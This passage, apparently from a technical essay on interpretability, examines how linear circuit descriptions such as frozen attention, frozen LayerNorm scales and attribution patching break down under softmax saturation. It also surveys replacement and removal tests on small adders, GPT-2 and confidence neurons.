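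The gain by itself is also weak evidence of a mechanism, because it is a linear factor that the next matrix can cancel. Sharing makes that harder here, since the same five numbers must work in three places. Even so, a large gain on the ramp would not show that the model computes with the division.

The 67-parameter model has the same design except for a separate output matrix in its MLP, but its gains are quite different. They are 0.40 and 6.57 for the digit dimensions, 3.18 and 3.11 for the circular part of the position code, and 4.98 for the ramp. The model therefore amplifies one digit coordinate 16 times as much as the other. This is consistent with the guide's account, in which one coordinate of the averaged digits encodes their sum. In the 57-parameter model, the two digit coordinates have nearly equal gains, so if it reads the sum from one coordinate, another matrix must select that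 coordinate.

Zarechnev and Claude conclude that the added constraint forced training into a qualitatively different solution. This is plausible but not established, because the two published models also come from different random seeds, and the constraint may not be what made the gains differ. Some differences in the weights also don't matter. For example, the rotation is +28.0 degrees in one model and −29.4 degrees in the other, but reversing the sign of a rotation changes no attention score if half the rows of the shared query-key matrix change sign too.

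The paper's account of carries is even less settled. According to the introduction, the model has to predict each carry from the input digits because the earlier output digits don't exist yet, but they do exist when the sum is written right to left. Elsewhere, the paper says that the 57-parameter model carries through the digits it has already written, and describes this as a new mechanism brought about by reusing weights. The second account is more plausible, because a single head that read only the input would have to weight ten places finely enough to tell 9,999,999,999 + 1 from 9,999,999,998 + 1, whereas the digit just written already distinguishes them.

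Changing that digit would help decide between the accounts. In Ganesan's adder, replacing the 8 written for 3 + 5 with a 2 raises $t-o$ from 0 to 6, which is above the threshold, so the model incorrectly adds a carry. The change would not affect an adder that computed its carries from the input alone.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, held a trained adder to a much stricter standard, requiring its algorithm and circuit to be verified, edge cases included, with no known way to fail. They report that their transformer for $n$-digit addition meets this standard. A perfect score on 10,010 sums cannot show that MicroAdder meets it. The score also reveals little about the method an adder uses. The hand-coded adders by Alexlitz and Ganesan both pass the same test, although one stores the entire sum in a single activation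 and the other never handles more than a pair of digits and a carry.

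## Where linear circuit descriptions go wrong

Two networks that add in different ways can pass the same test, so telling them apart requires examining their internals. Researchers usually simplify a network first by freezing its attention patterns, freezing its normalization scales, or using gradients to estimate the effect of a change. Each shortcut is exact under certain conditions. Saturation can violate those conditions, and the resulting description can still look complete.

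### Frozen attention patterns

If a head's attention weights are fixed at their values from one run, its output is a sum of contributions from the positions it attends to. This sum is exact for the recorded input and stays exact under any change that doesn't alter the attention weights. In the 57-parameter adder, for example, attention depends only on position, so the weights from one addition apply to all others.

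The presence test for the letter b is different because the choice of token is the result. Suppose a single b has an attention score 8 higher than that of BOS, the fallback token, so its recorded weight is 0.9997. If an a replaces the b, the frozen head copies the a's value vector with that same weight, whereas the real head attends to BOS instead.

Repeated letters cause a second error. With two b's in the list, each has almost exactly half of the attention, so the frozen sum splits the head's output evenly between them. This suggests that removing one b would halve the signal. In the real head, the other b then receives almost all of the attention, and the total weight on b falls by less than 0.0002.

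Saturation makes the frozen attention pattern more accurate for small changes. If b's lead over BOS shrinks from 8 to 6, b's attention weight falls by only 0.002. The description fails once the lead is nearly gone, so a researcher who tests it only with small perturbations may miss the failure.

The same problem occurs in language models. Ameisen and colleagues, whose attribution graphs use frozen attention patterns, report many prompts on which the graphs are "essentially useless". One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction. The graph doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B"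 to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

### Frozen normalization scales

*Direct logit attribution* is a common use of frozen normalization scales. The method divides the vector that a component, such as an attention head, adds to the residual stream by the recorded final normalization scale, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get the component's share of each output logit. Apart from bias terms, the shares add up exactly to the logits on the recorded input. Subtracting a component's share predicts the logits without that component only if removing it leaves the scale unchanged.

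The XOR unit built earlier from one layer normalization is the extreme case. Its third output, a constant divided by the scale, depends on the inputs only through the scale. Once the scale is frozen, no linear path connects either input to that output, so both inputs get zero credit even though they completely determine it. The constant's contribution rises from 0.63 when the inputs agree to 1.41 when they differ, but neither frozen description explains why.

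The error can be large in a language model too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with the *direct effect* of every attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. They measured the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputing the normalization, and recording the change in the logit of the correct next token. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49 percent of the average effect size (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 66 percent). In a version of the model they fine-tuned to work without layer normalization, the difference was zero.

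Elhage and colleagues treated division by the scale as a reweighting of paths through the network. They point out in their appendix that the strengths of paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare, because those paths pass through different normalizations.

### One divisor for every component

Suppose two components write to a residual stream that is otherwise empty. Component A adds (3, 0) and component B adds (0, 4). The stream is then (3, 4), which has length 5. To keep the numbers simple, let the normalization divide by the length, which gives (0.6, 0.8). Let the output logit be the sum of these two coordinates, 1.4.

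| | Share with the scale frozen | Logit after removal | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Component B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The frozen shares of A and B add up to 1.4, but the actual drops from removing each one add up to 0.8. Removing A shortens the stream from 5 to 4, which raises B's contribution from 0.8 to 1.0 although B itself has not changed. This increase offsets part of the loss of A, so A looks less important than its frozen share suggests.

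In general, if the stream is a sum of vectors $c_1 + c_2 + \dots$, its squared length is

$$\Big\|\sum_i c_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|c_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i\cdot c_j$$

Every component therefore affects the divisor of every other. The second sum contains their overlaps, so a component that points the same way as the rest of the stream changes the divisor most. (Layer normalization subtracts the mean first, which does not change the argument.)

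Researchers often remove a component, or *ablate* it, to find out what it does. *Self-repair* is the name for what happens when the rest of the network makes up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the final normalization contributes to it. They had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair. If $S$ is the normalization scale before an ablation and $S'$ the scale after it, the logit of the correct token changes by

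$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the direct effect of the head, calculated with the old scale. The formula applies if nothing else in the network responds. Take a logit of 10 and a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If its removal lowers the scale by 2 percent, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. This small change in the scale has hidden almost two fifths of the head's effect, because it acts on the whole logit of 10. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit would *rise* by 0.07, and a helpful head would look harmful.

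Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The method of removal made a difference:

| What replaced the head's output | Tokens on which the scale shrank |
|---|---|
| The head's output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| The head's average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

They suggest that the scale shrinks because a useful head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, while its replacement usually does not. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. No later component could respond to its removal, so the scale alone caused the increase.

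Rushing and Nanda put the layer-normalization scale's contribution to self-repair at about 30 percent across several models, but it is not entirely clear what this is a percentage of. They calculate it as a fraction of the head's direct effect, limited to between 0 and 100 percent for each token, but elsewhere describe it as a fraction of the total self-repair. They call the figure directional rather than precise. Some of the repair also came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it once the head is removed.

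This compensation may serve no purpose. Rushing and Nanda regard the part due to scale as a side effect of the arithmetic, and advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or hold the normalization fixed during ablation. A network might still use the coupling. In many language models, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that this growth clears away old information, because large new vectors increase the divisor and shrink everything written earlier.

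### Gradients on a plateau

*Activation patching* is the standard way to measure a component's effect. A researcher runs the model on two similar inputs, copies the component's activation from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in *AtP* for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

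Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper approximation. If $M$ is the output measure, $a$ the activation and $\delta$ the change to it, the true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$.

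In the presence test, the attention weight on b is far from linear in the scores. When the input has one b and all other tokens except BOS score too low to matter, this weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is b's score minus BOS's score. At $s=8$, the slope of this curve is 0.000335.

| Lead of b lowered from 8 to | True change in weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.002 | −0.0007 |
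| 4 | −0.018 | −0.0013 |
| 2 | −0.119 | −0.0020 |
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.0027 |
| −8 | −0.999 | −0.0054 |

Lowering the lead to 0 makes b tie with BOS and lose half of the attention. The gradient estimate for this change is too small by a factor of almost 190, so ranking components by such estimates would place this score near the bottom.

In the other direction, attribution patching exaggerates the effect. When two softmax inputs are tied, the slope is 0.25. The gradient estimate for raising one input by 8 is therefore a gain of 2.0 in its weight, but the weight can't exceed 1 and the true gain is about 0.5. Whether attribution patching misses an effect or exaggerates it can thus depend on which of the two runs supplies the gradient.

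Gradients can also vanish in a normalization. In the two cases where the XOR unit's inputs differ, their sum is 0 and the third output is at its peak, where the slope is zero. The gradient therefore predicts that flipping one input will have no effect, but the output falls from 1.41 to 0.63. In the two cases where the inputs agree, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.51, while the actual rise is 0.78.

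Kramár and colleagues removed the softmax from the approximation. When they patch a query or key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. In the presence test, this gives the correct change of −0.50. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the correction greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that attribution patching ranked too low. Replacing many of the ones it had missed changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation. The correction applies only to patches of the queries and keys themselves, but for changes further upstream, the method still estimates the effect on the attention weights with the gradient of the softmax.

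Exact recomputation for one key at a time doesn't help when several tokens can replace one another. With two b's, lowering either score to 0 changes their combined weight by less than 0.0002, but lowering both changes it by 0.33. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this *attention self-repair* and proves that it makes gradients vanish. The softmax gradient derived earlier depends on how much a token's effect differs from the attention-weighted average. When two identical tokens hold nearly all the attention, their effect is close to that average. The gradient on either score is therefore close to zero, even though each token's weight is about one half.

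As a remedy, Edin and colleagues compute the softmax's gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention over more positions. At a temperature of 2, for example, a single b that leads BOS by 8 gets the weight it would otherwise have at a lead of 4. The product of the weights on b and BOS, which appears in the gradient, rises from 0.0003 to 0.018. They found this adjustment by trial, as an approximation to lowering several scores at once.

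Edin and colleagues also correct an error unrelated to saturation. If a variable $X$ affects both the query and the key, it is a factor in the score twice, and the gradient estimate counts its effect twice. With $X=3$ and weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so they halve it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, look for a general warning sign. They expand the error of the estimate as

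$$\Delta-\hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Their reliability score is the size of the first term divided by the size of $\hat\Delta$. If it is close to 1 or higher, the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

For the presence test, with the lead lowered from 8 to 0, the second-order term is −0.0107. The reliability score is therefore 4, which correctly indicates that the estimate is untrustworthy. Adding the term gives −0.013, still far from the true change of −0.50, because the curve is almost flat at the starting point and a second derivative taken there contains little information about the drop. Another version of Zhang and Wang's method divides the change into several steps and takes new derivatives at each. Five steps give −0.476, about 95 percent of the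 true change. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 percent.

Saturation can also hide the warning sign that a linear description will fail. At a score gap of 19, 32-bit rounding can make the winner's weight exactly 1, as described earlier, and the weight's computed first and second derivatives may both be zero. A correction calculated only from those derivatives at the starting point would then be zero too.

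To test how much normalization contributes to the error in real models, Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching in GPT-2 Small with and without it. They used 480 prompts that the model should complete with the correct one of two names, and patched the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate, which suggests that other nonlinearities are the main source of error in that setting. The test doesn't show how much of the error comes from the softmax, because the MLPs are nonlinear too.

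Zhang and Wang attribute the errors in linear estimates to the response of the whole downstream network. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang class the fix by Kramár and colleagues as a local correction of this kind, but that fix recomputes the softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature. Their finding is compatible with that of Kramár and colleagues because, for a query or key, the softmax is the first step of the downstream network.

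### Attribution graphs and the missing scores

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by perturbing both an 18-layer language model and its linearized replacement and comparing the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies accumulated over further layers, and the changes diverged far more in size than in direction. They suspect that the missing normalization denominators are responsible, which is plausible because a frozen scale cannot shrink in response to a larger vector, but they do not report a test that isolates this cause.

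For this comparison they froze the attention patterns in the original model as well, so the figure of 0.8 includes none of the error that comes from ignoring changes in attention. They note a similar limit on experiments that confirm individual edges. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass, because the experiment measures the same linear effect that defines the edge. Only the downstream effects provide a real test.

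Kamath and colleagues added the part about attention by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If feature $f$ has strength $a_f$ and direction $v_f$, the attention score, leaving out its constant scaling factor, is

$$s = \sum_{f\,\in\,\text{query}}\;\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{key}} a_f\,a_g\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

This is called *QK attribution*. The sum is exact for a given input when any normalization before the head is again replaced by a linear map. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. They keep this manageable by using features at every layer, so that each edge passes through only one layer of heads. The drawback is that paths through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the attributions there may hold only for inputs near the given prompt.

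The new terms supply the missing explanation for the Aunt Sally prompt. At the first "Sally", a feature representing the name of an aunt or uncle raises the scores of the heads that later copy the name. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of those heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

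The Sally experiment required changing roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When the attention patterns of the remaining heads were frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when some heads stop attending to the name, later heads start attending to it instead. Explaining one head's score would not reveal this.

Individual scores also don't explain the attention weights, which depend on the differences between scores in a row. In the presence test, a pair of features can account for the 8 points by which b leads BOS. If b is missing, BOS gets the attention with a score of 0 because every other position scores lower, and there may be no large positive term to explain this. Conversely, a component that all the keys share may add 20 to every score in the row. It would be the largest contribution but would not change any attention weight.

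It helps to attribute the difference between a position's score and the average of the others. This difference is still a sum of feature contributions, and anything common to all positions cancels. But the average can hide another position with nearly the same score. If two tokens score 8.0 and 7.9 and a thousand others score 0, each of the two is about 8 points above the average of the rest. But the two split most of the attention almost evenly, and which gets more depends on the 0.1 difference between them.

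Newer methods still analyze attention scores. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduce ACC++, which traces a circuit for a single prompt by examining why each head attends where it does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable directions and attributes the scores to them in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Its attributions cover only the scores before the softmax, which are still linear in the query.

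### Where the shortcuts hold up

A frozen description measures something narrower than an ablation does. It gives each component's exact contribution to one particular output, with the attention weights and layer-norm divisor fixed at their values from that run. These contributions add up to the output, but the effects of ablations generally do not.

Freezing can even help in the search for important components. Ordinary gradients include the compensation through the normalization scale, which makes a useful component look weaker than it is. Edin and colleagues therefore hold the scale constant when computing gradients. Together with their two other corrections, this gave the best results in the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of such methods. Rushing and Nanda add that a search for circuits only has to separate important components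 from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an error of 30 percent will rarely change the selection. Freezing would still fail for the XOR unit, where the frozen description gives both inputs exactly zero.

Normalization scales also often vary little, as in the 57-parameter adder and in Arch222's adder with its large constant, but they can differ a great deal between positions. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position is typically almost ten times as long as the others. This difference alone is not a problem for a frozen description, which records a separate scale for every position.

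But even a small change in the scale can matter. In the example with a logit of 10, a 2 percent change hid almost two fifths of a head's effect. The scale is steady enough only if its fractional change, multiplied by the whole logit, is small compared with the component's effect, so the scale must be steadier for components with smaller effects.

### What a fuller description would state

A fuller description of a head that selects would give the *score margins*, meaning how far the chosen token's score leads the next one, and the *fallback*, meaning where the attention goes when no token matches. For the presence test, two margins of 8 would be enough, one for b over BOS and one for BOS over everything else. The head then has two cases, b present or b absent, each with its own linear description. The description can be this short because saturation leaves almost nothing between the two cases.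 A head with graded attention, like the one that adds up the letters c, e, i and j, needs the full softmax formula.

The margins are large enough only over a certain input range. When b is absent and BOS leads every other token by 8, BOS keeps at least 99 percent of the attention as long as there are no more than 30 other tokens. With about 3,000, it keeps only half. The model's lists have ten letters, so the two-case description is safe for them, but applying it to long lists requires accounting for this limit.

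For a computation by normalization, the description has to include the *divisor* as a function of the input. In the XOR unit, it is $\sqrt{(s^2+1)/2}$, where $s$ is the sum of the two inputs. If the vector has further components, with a mean of zero and squares that add up to $R$, the third output becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2s^2+2+R}}$$

for a vector with $n$ components in total. The term $2s^2$ is 0 when the inputs differ and 8 when they agree. One fixed threshold can therefore separate the two cases exactly when $R$ varies by less than 8 from input to input. The rest of the stream may be large, provided that its size is steady enough.

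Gross and colleagues had to establish conditions of this kind for their proofs about models that find the largest of several numbers. The proofs cover every possible list, including those where the attention head does not clearly select one number.

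## Testing for reliance by replacing or removing the operations

A description of a network that includes its score margins and divisors lets us predict what would happen if the softmax or layer normalization's division worked differently. The most direct way to test the prediction is to change the operation in the trained network, keep the weights fixed, and see whether the answers are still right. Observing a sharp attention pattern or a varying divisor isn't enough to show that the network uses it, because the answers may not depend on it.

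### Replacing the softmax

Two replacements are informative when used together. *Hard selection* gives all of a head's attention to the position with the highest score, or splits it evenly among positions tied for the highest score. A *fixed pattern* gives each position its average weight over many inputs, regardless of the current input.

The presence test for the letter b should still work under hard selection, which only raises the weight on b from 0.9997 to 1. It should fail if the attention weights are fixed at their averages. Sixty-five percent of random ten-letter lists drawn from a to j contain a b, so the average weight is 6.5 percent on each letter position and 35 percent on BOS. With these weights, the head would copy a little of every letter, and two b's would give twice the signal of one.

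Head 3 in the same model, which adds up the letters c, e, i and j, should fail with hard selection. By the rough estimate given earlier, BOS has the highest score however many of the four letters occur. BOS would therefore get all the attention, and the four letters would no longer affect the count.

In the 57-parameter adder, attention depends only on position, so replacing the attention weights with a fixed pattern doesn't change the output. Deleting the head would still ruin the answers, because the adder needs attention to bring two digits together.

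| Replacement | If accuracy holds | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Hard selection | The small weights on other positions are unnecessary | The head needs graded weights, or the replacement broke a tie |
| Fixed pattern | The attention need not respond to the input | The attention must respond to the input |
| Average normalization scale | The answers don't need a varying divisor | The variation matters, or the average is a bad fit for some tokens |

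Ganesan's adder averages two digits with equal scores. If rounding puts one score ahead by a millionth, hard selection copies only that digit and the sum is wrong. The replacement should therefore treat scores that close as tied.

A network may also have a second way to get the answer. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how a model the size of GPT-2 Small chooses between a single and a double closing quote. Removing two heads that a search had picked out for this task still left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct. Replacing the softmax in such heads could therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged even if both heads use it to select the opening quote, so the test has to include the second way or measure the heads' own outputs.

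### Replacing the normalization scale

The corresponding test for normalization divides by the average scale instead of each input's own scale. In the XOR unit, the scale is 0.71 when the inputs differ and 1.58 when they agree. Dividing by the average, 1.14, gives a third output of 0.87 in all four cases, so a threshold of 1 misclassifies half of them.

Changing the final normalization can affect a model's outputs without changing its accuracy. If no bias follows the division, a wrong divisor multiplies all the output logits by the same factor, so the highest stays the highest. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built parity transformer, a constant divisor would, in exact arithmetic, still give every answer the right sign. But if the constant suits strings with 10 positions, the output for 100 positions is a hundredth as large, and the probability of the right answer is close to one half. The test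 therefore needs to record the loss, which depends on the probability given to the right answer, as well as the accuracy.

A large drop in performance is also ambiguous. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) found that fixing all of GPT-2 Small's normalization scales at once broke the model beyond repair. Its loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined (NaN), whereas guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

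This doesn't show that GPT-2 uses its divisors to compute something. The vectors at the first position and at end-of-text markers are much longer than the others, so dividing them by a typical scale leaves them far too long for the layers that follow. A fairer test gives these tokens their own average scale. If the network still fails, the next step is to hold one layer's scale constant at a time and see which inputs the network gets wrong.

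### What retraining changes

A researcher can also remove an operation and train the network further, or train a new one without it. Success shows that a network of this kind can do the task without the operation. It is only weak evidence about whether the original network relied on the operation, because training can find another method.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs that choose positions from the tokens and their order. Further training restored the right answers, but the network had learned to bypass the programs.

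The GPT-2-sized model also bypassed the programs. After more training, it answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, and removing the programs changed none of its answers. Most of the bypass existed before this training, since the model had already answered 1,256 prompts correctly without the two heads. Training extended the bypass to the remaining 24. Somani then froze every parameter outside the programs' heads and trained only the matrices that carry the programs' output. This restriction prevents training from building a new bypass, because removing the programs also removes everything that training changed.

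Comparisons between separately trained architectures have the same limit. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that on regression tasks, in which a model infers a function from examples in its input, both softmax attention and layer normalization did worse than attention without a softmax. The paper argues that normalization loses information about the inputs and targets, and suggests that the difference may be negligible in deep, wide transformers. Like the grid-counting experiments by Ouellette and colleagues, this comparison shows which architecture suits a task. To find out whether a trained softmax layer uses its nonlinearity, one could fit a linear attention layer to that layer's outputs and replace the softmax layer with it in the same network.

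### The docstring model

One small language model, with four layers of attention and no MLPs, is said to compute with normalization. Its training data included Python code. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how it predicts argument names in a docstring, the text that documents a function. If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already described load and size, the next name should be files.

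The model predicts the right name about 75 percent of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to rule out simpler methods such as counting lines, which lowered accuracy to 56 percent, where chance is 17 percent. They then traced the circuit by activation patching between prompts with different argument names. With only eight heads, the model reached 42 percent accuracy, and adding three more raised this to 58 percent.

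Several of their experiments are replacement tests for attention:

- **Head 0.5** (layer 0, head 5) matters a great deal, since corrupting its output changed the lead of the right answer's logit by up to 1.1. But forcing every token to attend only to itself in this head cost less than 0.1. The head mostly transforms the current token, and its attention hardly needs to respond to anything else.
- **Head 0.4** gives roughly constant attention scores, so the share that goes to BOS falls as more tokens come before the current one. A later head apparently uses this share to tell which docstring line is the most recent. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at two argument names reversed the later head's preference between them, while swapping the positional embeddings barely affected it.

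The trained model therefore uses the softmax's division in head 0.4 to encode position, and an intervention supports this interpretation. The last step of the circuit is far from saturated. The two heads that copy the answer attend to the right argument only about twice as much as to the others, a score gap of 0.7.

There is much less evidence on normalization. Heimersheim and Janiak seriously considered whether layer normalization was part of the algorithm, but they published no experiment that replaced a normalization scale or held it fixed, and their list of open questions doesn't mention it. Their published docstring analysis doesn't support the claim that small transformers compute with normalization, although one commenter on *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, an article on how normalization can stretch and fold data, vaguely recalled the docstring work as possible evidence for it and added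 that this memory might be false.

An easy test would be to replace the scale at the later head's input with its average at each position over many docstring prompts, and check whether the head still prefers the most recent line.

### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Heimersheim went on to remove normalization from a larger model. Fixing all the scales of GPT-2 Small at once had failed, but fixing them one at a time, with some training after each step, worked. Baroni and colleagues, with Heimersheim as coordinator, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters:

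1. Fine-tune the model briefly with normalization in place.
2. Pick one normalization and replace its scale with the current average over a batch of text. What remains is a linear map.
3. Train for a few steps until the loss recovers, then move on to the next one. The order is the inputs to the MLPs, the inputs to queries and keys, the inputs to values, and last the normalization before the unembedding.
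4. Throughout, add a penalty when the final vectors at different positions have different standard deviations. Without it, the method didn't scale to the larger models.

Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary copies for the same number of steps, to separate the effect of removal from that of extra training. The losses below are for held-out web text.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | With normalization | Without | Increase |
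|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token is about 2.5 percent lower. Longer training didn't close the gap. Somani later used a similar method on a GPT-2-sized model whose softmax he had replaced with *sparsemax*, which gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. Removing all 25 normalizations raised the loss by 0.009.

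On the Pile, a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL without normalization was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. These raised its average loss to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters, the gap to the original shrank to 0.025.

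Training had also made the vectors inside the models more uniform, so that one constant divisor would suit them all. In GPT-2 Medium, one head in layer 3 normally lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, but without normalization the length stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention also fell, from 55 to 45 percent.

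Removing normalization made direct logit attribution exact but did not improve attribution patching. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement in direct logit attribution, because its error was still 58 percent in the ordinary fine-tuned copy. Baroni and colleagues say the remaining errors in attribution patching come from the softmax and the MLPs.

*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, concludes that normalization is not essential for comparable performance in these models. The first version, which had a different title, concluded more broadly that layer normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The evidence fits the narrower conclusion better, because the original GPT-2 uses its final normalization for at least one purpose.

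### Neurons that act through the divisor

GPT-2's last MLP contains a few neurons, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, that have large output weights but little direct effect on the output logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what they do. The unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output makes the residual vector longer, which raises the divisor in the final layer normalization and shrinks every logit.

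Suppose the stream has length 10 and the two leading tokens have logits of 6 and 4. If these were the only two tokens, their probabilities would be 88 and 12 percent. A neuron now adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that does not directly affect the logits. The length rises to 12.5 and the logits fall to 4.8 and 3.2, giving probabilities of 83 and 17 percent. The model makes the same prediction with less confidence. If the divisor were frozen, the logits would stay at 6 and 4, and the neuron would seem to have no effect.

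Stolfo and colleagues tested this without retraining the model. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, first with the divisor free to respond (the total effect, TE) and then with the divisor held at its original value (the direct effect, DE). The share of the effect that passes through the divisor is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

The direct and total effects differed substantially for six selected neurons in GPT-2 Small, measured over 25,600 tokens. For some of the six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In repetitive text, where a model could assign too much probability to the repetition continuing, these neurons lower the model's confidence.

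The removal experiments are consistent with this account. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium and in the version without normalization. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages raised the original's loss but had no effect on the other version. The effect was also weaker in the ordinary fine-tuned copy, so fine-tuning alone explains part of the change. The version without normalization was more confident and less well calibrated than the original, and the average entropy of its predictions was 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that this is only partly because the confidence neurons no longer have an effect.

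Removing normalization from GPT-2 therefore increases its loss only slightly, even though the original model uses normalization to adjust its confidence. Frozen scales hide how these neurons control that confidence. Heimersheim had argued that, because removal succeeded, frozen scales were unlikely to hide important behaviour, and he may be right about which token the model predicts. He also wrote that nobody knew whether findings about the model without normalization would transfer to the original.

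### How far GPT-2 bears on toy models

Toy models differ from GPT-2 in a way that makes a constant divisor less likely to work. If a vector has $d$ independent, normally distributed components of equal variance and mean zero, its length varies by a fraction of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

from one vector to the next. That is 2.6 percent for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, 12.5 percent for 32 dimensions and about 32 percent for the five dimensions of the smallest trained adder. Trained vectors aren't random, and in that adder the circular digit code keeps the divisor of the first normalization nearly constant. But in general, a single component can move the divisor much more in a small stream than in a large one.

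The training objective also matters. Confidence neurons are useful when the next word is uncertain and confident mistakes are heavily penalized, so they help much less on a task with one right answer for every input. A toy model may also have no MLP, which leaves fewer ways to compute a nonlinear function if the division is removed.

So the GPT-2 results leave open whether a toy model uses its divisors. The parity models trained by Hahn and Rofin would be good ones to test, since their weights suggest that they rely on normalization to amplify small differences. Holding the scale at its average for each string length would show whether the answers depend on how the scale varies between strings of the same length. Reducing the amplification would be a separate test, because a constant divisor can also amplify.

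### Constant attention in modular addition

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on removing the softmax's response to its input. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention weights, so its attention could only add the two numbers' vectors together.

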